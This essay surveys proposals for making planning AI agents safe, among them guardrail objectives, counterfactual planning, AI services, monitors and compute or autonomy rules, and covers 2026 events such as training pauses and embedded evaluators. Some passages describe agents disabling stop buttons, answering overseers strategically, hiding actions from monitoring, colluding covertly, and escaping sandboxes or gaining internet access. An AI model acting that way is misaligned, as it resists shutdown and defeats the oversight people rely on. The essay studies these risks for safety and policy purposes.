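Yann LeCun would let an agent plan and act, but only under objectives that its designers build in. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he describes an agent with a world model, a module that proposes actions and a cost module that scores the predicted results. Given a task, the agent searches for the actions with the lowest predicted cost. The designers hard-code part of the cost module so that the agent can't learn to bypass it. LeCun later called these hard-coded terms guardrail objectives.

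In LeCun's design, a household robot could have a guardrail against moving a knife quickly near people. The robot would check this guardrail each time it planned, however the request was worded. A language model learns from examples to refuse dangerous requests, and an unusual wording may still get it to comply.

The strength of the guardrail depends on how it enters the score. Suppose it adds a penalty of 10 for hitting someone. A quick movement with a 1% chance of hitting someone then has an expected penalty of 0.1, so the robot makes the movement if the time saved is worth more than that in the score. A strict limit would rule out the movement however much time it saved, but a robot with many strict limits may find no permitted action in a crowded kitchen.

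In either case, the robot applies the guardrail to predictions from its own world model. If the model leaves out a child behind a curtain, the guardrail won't protect the child. LeCun expects engineers to improve guardrails gradually, as they did with jet engines. Gradual improvement works when early failures are small and people notice them, but it works less well for an agent that can hide a failure or cause one that nobody can repair.

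### Counterfactual planning

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes agents that plan in an altered model of the world. The agent learns as accurate a model as it can, and the designers then change a particular part of a copy. The agent works out its best action in the altered copy and takes that action in the real world.

For instance, the designers can cut the link between a stop button and the agent. Suppose a warehouse robot expects a reward of 10 for finishing its work and nothing if someone stops it first. It estimates a 50% chance of being stopped, and disabling the button would reduce its reward by 1.

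| Model used for planning | Value of leaving the button alone | Value of disabling it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | 5 | 9 |
| Altered model, in which the button does nothing | 10 | 9 |

The robot disables the button if it plans with the accurate model, but with the altered one it expects no benefit from doing so, and the real button still works. The bonus that makes a planner indifferent to shutdown must keep matching the planner's estimates, while this method needs no such number. Designers can also make the altered world end after a short time, which limits how far ahead the agent plans, as myopic training does.

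However, the robot has no incentive to keep the button working. If the shortest route runs over the button's cable, the robot will cut the cable to save a few seconds, because the cable makes no difference in its planning model. It also doesn't prepare for a sudden stop, for example by keeping heavy loads close to the ground. The designers could add penalties for both problems, but only if they anticipate them.

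Developers also have to find the right link to cut. This is simple in a small hand-written model, but a large neural network may represent the button in a form that nobody can locate. Even if they cut the link for the button, the robot still has a reason to guard its plug if it can predict that someone will pull it out instead.

### Services instead of agents

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that people could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a large collection of services rather than from a single agent that pursues its own goals. Each service would do one kind of task, such as translating a text or designing a bridge, with a fixed amount of time and computing power. Some services could develop new ones, so the collection could learn to do anything that a general agent could.

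Planning would also be a service. To plan a new railway, a city could get proposals from several systems, have others check for flaws and estimate costs, and let officials choose. None of the systems would need to have the goal of getting the railway built. Engineers already divide large projects this way, and separate services are easier to test than one system that does everything.

The main objection is economic. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that people will turn tools into agents because agents are faster and more useful. A company that waits for people to compare proposals may lose to a competitor that lets its system act. Companies' current use of coding agents suggests that this pressure is real. But most of these agents work on a limited task and then stop, which is consistent with part of Drexler's argument.

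Services that are each safe on their own can also cause harm in combination. If one system sets prices, another orders stock and a third decides whom to lay off, they may together run a company in a way that nobody chose. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether their guarantees hold when several of their predictors interact.

### Checking a plan with the agent's own model

People could also let an agent make plans and use its knowledge to check them. Under the theorem that capable agents contain a world model, an observer can recover that model from the agent's choices. The check would then work as follows:

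1. The observer asks the agent many either-or questions and computes the probabilities implied by its answers.
2. The agent proposes a plan.
3. A separate program runs the plan through the recovered model and looks for outcomes that the goal does not mention.
4. People reject the plan or ask the agent to change it.

This could reveal side effects that the agent predicted and ignored because its objective gave them no weight, but not dangers that the agent failed to predict.

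Small errors in the recovered model can also hide large risks. Suppose each of a plan's 50 steps fails 1% of the time, but the recovered model gives every step a 100% chance of success. The plan then looks certain to succeed, although it succeeds only 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% of the time.

Scale is another obstacle. The simulated environment with 20 states and 5 actions had 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 probabilities to recover. Nobody could question an agent about every state of a city, so an observer would have to choose the parts of the model that matter for a particular plan. An agent that knew the purpose of the questions might also answer them strategically, which would break the theorem's assumption that it is trying to reach the goals it receives.

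### Turning a predictor into an agent

A user can easily turn a predictor into a planner. A short program lists possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each is to achieve a goal, carries out the best one and repeats the process. The combined system pursues the goal the user typed in, even though the predictor still has no goal of its own.

A program that uses a predictor to plan can seek power and cause side effects like any other planner, even though the predictor itself does not seek power. An honest predictor removes the danger that the system secretly pursues another goal, but its predictions could be very useful to a malicious user.

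Bengio told Wiblin that he wants to build agents this way, by asking for the probability that an action will achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal. That question can favor the more dangerous of two plans. Suppose one plan succeeds safely 90% of the time and otherwise causes a disaster, while another succeeds safely 85% of the time and otherwise just fails. The first plan is more likely to achieve both goals, but a separate limit on the risk of harm, like the one in the guardrail, would rule it out.

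In April, Bengio believed he could extend his mathematical guarantees to such agents, but the July paper leaves this to future work. He also told Wiblin that he now thinks an AI-supported dictatorship is probably more likely than accidental loss of control, partly because he sees a technical way to avoid losing control. Scientist AI would do little to prevent such a dictatorship if the people in charge could remove the guardrail.

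### Predictions that change the outcome

A predictor can also influence the world without any program around it, as the traffic forecast did. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing if people believe it is safe. If the predictor publishes a figure above 20%, customers withdraw their money and the chance rises to 90%. Forecasts of 5% and 90% would both be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which to publish, even though publishing 90% makes the bank far more likely to fail.

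Under the 2025 proposal, the system would predict events in an imagined world where it does not exist or has no influence. It then cannot steer events through these predictions, but they may be wrong once people read them. The 2026 version treats publication as an intervention, so the system estimates what would happen if it published each possible figure. If several figures would come true, separate code chooses between them by rules people can inspect, such as preferring the one that would cause the least harm.

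This puts the decision where people can see it, which is better than leaving it to the network. But whoever writes the rules gains influence over every event that depends on what people expect, including elections and financial markets. Bengio and colleagues earlier proposed that the guardrail withhold predictions that would affect an election.

### Whether the guard can keep up

According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio has said that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. This is a practical problem for LawZero because a model comparable to the leading commercial ones would cost billions of dollars, according to Wiblin's summary of the interview, and C$300 million would not pay for it. LawZero would need support from governments or large AI companies, and critics doubt that it will be ready in time.

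A weaker guard may still help where checking is easier than planning, as with a formal proof, or where it can simply block access to a dangerous tool. It is much less reliable against an agent that can keep trying. If a guard misses 1% of harmful plans, and an agent submits 100 versions of such a plan, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

if the guard's errors are independent. The operator can reduce this risk by stopping the agent after a few rejections. Bengio suggests using the same model as both agent and guard, so that neither has an incentive to outwit the other. This would not help with his nearer-term plan to monitor other companies' agents. It would also give the agent and guard the same blind spots.

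### Small risks across many plans

Even a very good guard lets through some risk with each plan. If it approves 10,000 plans a day, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm, the expected number of harms in a year is

10,000 × 365 × 0.000001 = 3.65

If the risks are independent, the chance of a year without any harm is about 2.6%. This may be acceptable if the harm is a lost parcel, but not if it is a chemical leak. To limit the expected number of harms to one per century, the operator would need an average risk of one in 365 million per plan.

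Approved steps can also combine into a larger plan. Suppose 100 answers each raise the log-odds of a disaster by 0.09, just below the threshold of 0.1. If these increases add up, the odds grow by a factor of e⁹, or about 8,100, and a one-in-a-million risk becomes about 0.8%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest setting a fixed risk budget for the whole series, with each approval using up part of it.

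Such a budget requires very precise estimates of small risks, which are hard to confirm by testing. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than one in 365 million per plan, an operator would need about 1.1 billion plans in a row without harm. At 10,000 plans a day, that would take 300 years.

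## Rules and preparations by governments and companies

If testing cannot establish that a planner is safe enough, regulators need another basis for deciding which planners developers may build. Cohen and colleagues propose banning long-term planning agents that are sufficiently capable, and backing the ban with strict controls on the resources needed to build them.

### A ban that does not depend on tests

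The ban covers only systems that are both long-term planning agents, meaning they are designed to pursue a goal over a long horizon, and "dangerously capable". A delivery company's route planner meets at most the first condition and a very large translation program at most the second, so both would stay legal.

Regulators would judge the second condition without running the system. In his interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen described roughly this procedure:

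1. List the capabilities that would let an agent escape human control and take over infrastructure.
2. Estimate what resources and what kind of training could produce them.
3. Forbid long-term planning agents built with that much, unless their developers can rule out the danger.

Cohen and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and controls on production to prevent people from building such agents unlawfully. To apply the rule, a regulator would need to know at least how much computation went into a system, what its training rewarded and over what period.

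Cohen considers training computation a crude but usable proxy for capability. He did not commit to a threshold. He first mentioned 10 to the power of "20 something" operations, then said it might be "30 something", which would be about ten billion times more.

Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate people. Such a system might need superhuman intelligence to predict what a person will write next, but its text would advance a goal no better than the person's own. Cohen concedes that someone might unlock an imitator's hidden abilities by retraining it towards another objective, so the exemption can't extend to whatever people later build from it. The exemption also covers less than it did in September 2024, when he gave the interview and described chatbots as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement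 learning.

### Objections to the ban

The ban would cover some useful systems. An agent that could plan ten years of drug research, for example, might meet both conditions and be harmless. Cohen accepts that there will be false positives and doubts that anyone can soon define the dangerous agents precisely. He argues that regulators can't wait for a better definition while nobody knows how to make such agents safe. This argument is persuasive for agents that could take over infrastructure, but weaker for the many less capable systems that a cautious threshold would also cover.

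The definition could also miss dangerous systems because it depends on what the designers intended. A model trained only on short tasks might still come to pursue long-term goals. A court also couldn't apply the word "long" without a number, since an agent that works on one assignment for four days has a long horizon compared with a chatbot but a short one compared with a company.

Another problem with measuring capability by resources is that the resources needed keep falling. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. A system that takes 10²⁵ operations today would take about 1.2 × 10²³ four years later. A threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would miss the later system, while one low enough to catch it would cover many more harmless systems.

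Builders in other countries may not comply with the ban. Cohen suggests restricting their access to the necessary hardware or signing treaties that include ways to verify compliance. Inspectors could probably count the chips in a large data centre, but they would find it much harder to establish what objective the people there are training a system to pursue, and the ban depends on both.

### Training compute or autonomous operation

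Existing rules mostly use training compute, the total number of calculations that went into training a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10²⁵ operations. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 4 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold.

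A threshold based on the computation used to develop a model can be applied before anyone tests the model, and it spares small developers most of the paperwork. But someone has to decide which computation counts, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) looks for rules that are hard to game and don't discourage responsible risk management. For example, if computation spent on safety work counted towards the total, a developer close to the threshold would have a reason to do less of it.

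Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that a limit on training compute ignores computation at run time, when an agent compares possible plans before acting. Much of an agent's ability to plan now comes from this computation. A limit on run-time computation would not work well either, because many people can run the same agent in parallel and one run can reuse results that another has stored. An agent that keeps learning can also learn the result of a long search, so that it needs hardly any computation the next time.

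Under one proposal, regulators would limit how many actions an agent takes in a row without human intervention. In the simplest version, agents may take T actions on their own once experience has shown that all sequences of up to T − 1 actions carry very low risk. After T actions, they need a person's supervision to continue. The limit might count only actions with effects outside the agent, such as commands to other software, and not each step of its reasoning. A developer would tell the regulator what actions the agent can take, how many it may take before a person steps in, and what evidence shows that shorter sequences are safe.

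*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), a paper by researchers at Hugging Face, opposes building systems that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance.

Consider an agent that does the purchasing for a chain of shops for a year. Its developer trained it to maximise profit over the whole year. It has 30 billion parameters and learned from 10 trillion tokens, so its training took

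6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹³ = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations

It places 5,000 orders in a row without asking anyone. Suppose the law allows 200.

| Test | The purchasing agent | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | Not covered |
| More than 200 autonomous actions | 5,000 | Over the limit |
| Ban on capable long-term planning agents | Plans for a year | Meets the definition, but legal unless regulators think its resources could make it dangerous |

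Adding the agent's run-time computation would not change the first result. If the agent considers 100 plans before each order and writes 10,000 tokens about each plan, it processes five billion tokens. At roughly two operations per parameter per token, that takes 3 × 10²⁰ operations, or one six-thousandth of its training compute. Conversely, a model the size of Llama 3.1 that answers one question at a time exceeds the compute threshold but stays well within the autonomy limit.

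The autonomy test fits the purchasing agent better, but it is weak against a capable planner. If an agent needs 1,000 actions to take control of the server it runs on, its record will look perfect through the first 999, and the regulator will then permit the last one. The test can also miss the combined activity of a group. If 1,200 agents take 50 actions each, every agent stays within the limit, although together they take 60,000 actions. Osogami would count the joint actions of cooperating agents, but the agents would have to report to one another or to a central controller, and he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. Agents that hide their cooperation, like those in the Hugging Face incident, would be even harder to handle. He presents the scheme as a baseline for further research and would keep training compute as one part of a wider system.

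### What the law requires in December 2026

The main rules in force require developers to assess and manage risks, and autonomous planning is one factor they must consider. None of these rules bans long-term planning agents or limits how many actions an agent may take.

| Measure | Legal force | What bears on autonomous planning |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents |
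| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the Act | Treats loss of control as a risk that signatories must always assess |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators |
| Company frameworks | Voluntary, except where a law requires companies to follow them | Each company chooses its own thresholds |

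The EU code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, change or shut down a model, and lists long-horizon planning among the capabilities that may contribute to it. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation in many cases. A company that refuses to sign must still meet the Act's requirements by other means.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading the control of its developer or user. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they manage risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. This matters because an agent can do harm before its developer releases it, as most of the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident did. As passed in 2025,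 the law does not require an independent audit. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required one, but the governor vetoed it in 2024.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, so a threshold that a company wrote voluntarily can become enforceable. But the thresholds for planning are vague. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists "long-range autonomy" as a subject for research, without the fixed thresholds it has for hacking and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework has a level for "instrumental reasoning", which a model reaches when it understands its situation and can hide its actions well enough that the company can no longer rule out it significantly undermining human control. This is close to Cohen's concern, but the company's response is to add safeguards, and the company itself decides when a model has reached the level.

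The federal government has relied on voluntary measures. President Biden's 2023 executive order used training compute to decide which developers had to report to the government, and President Trump repealed it. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and presented an accord to them in late September. The administration also has a framework for reviewing highly capable models. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls it "voluntary in name only" because companies that refuse to cooperate may face export controls. The article argues that the review should cover Meta's plan to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, the numbers needed to run the model. In August, Meta disclosed a breach involving an earlier version.

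The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by Yoshua Bengio, describes some of the risk these measures have to address. It found early signs of the capabilities needed for loss of control, but not at a level that would make it possible, and it reported that experts disagree widely about how likely it is. The report came out in February, five months before the Hugging Face incident.

### The training pauses

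OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. Alex Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026), in TIME magazine, describes the first pause, which the company announced in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI shifted resources to safety and later resumed training. In September, it again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access.

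The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI restarted training on 1 October. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed, and one in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web relies on.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The pauses therefore gave OpenAI time to find faults. Outsiders still can't tell whether it resumed because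 it had fixed enough of them, since OpenAI set the conditions for resuming and judged whether it had met them.

OpenAI has called for safety cases before large reinforcement-learning runs. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular activity is safe enough to go ahead. Like the ban that Cohen and his co-authors propose, this would put the burden of proof on the developer before training, but it would allow the run if the argument convinced the reviewers. Its value therefore depends on who the reviewers are and what they are allowed to see.

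### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same, with "employee-like access". More than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories want evaluators to keep full editorial control, publish the terms of their access and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They also want each company to use several evaluation organisations and let them disclose their disagreements.

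Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, says that a team from METR has started to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI announced its own programme a month later. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what the four organisations will examine:

- Apollo Research will study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect it.
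- METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and publish what it finds.

Evaluators who can follow a model's training need not rely only on tests of the finished model. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will spend four months studying whether training gives models an incentive to subvert oversight and whether anyone could detect such plans in the models' reasoning. Transluce's project will last six weeks, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

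The access falls short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of partners but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge, although it may meet the weaker terms of the White House accord.

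The restrictions on conversations are a particular concern because in October OpenAI dismissed three employees who, it said, had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whatever the reason, Balesni said former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and evaluators may learn less from people who fear for their jobs.

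Even full access would not give evaluators the power to stop a training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the evaluations may accomplish little if the findings barely influence companies' decisions. It proposes that developers state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to verify or refute. A claim such as "our monitors would catch an agent that hides its actions" is easier to check than a general assurance that a model is safe.

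Courts may put more pressure on companies than the pledges do. In November, California sued OpenAI. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and accused the company of putting growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

### The case against slowing down

Opponents of an AI slowdown emphasize the harm it would do. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that any deceleration of AI will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented. Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. According to CNBC, Trump does not want to impede an industry that drives the economy and the stock market. Many who share these views add that if American companies stop, Chinese companies will still develop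 the technology, and it will be in less trustworthy hands.

Opponents of SB 1047 called it speculative to legislate against catastrophes that current models could not cause. Cohen finds this charge evasive, because those who make it seldom say which premise of the argument for the danger is false. He also suspects that investors would oppose liability for disasters less strongly if they thought disasters were impossible. But a company may reasonably fear paperwork, lawsuits and penalties over harms it never causes. Academics also worried that the bill would deprive them of open models, which they can study in ways that closed systems don't allow.

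Suppose society would lose 1 unit of benefit from a year's delay and 1,000 from a catastrophe. The delay is worth it if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.1 percentage points. People who fear a catastrophe think this threshold is easy to meet. Those who expect rivals to continue can accept the same figures and still reject the delay, because they think a pause by one company or country would hardly lower the probability and might raise it. Their objection is much weaker against an agreement that also binds the rivals, provided each side can check that the others are complying.
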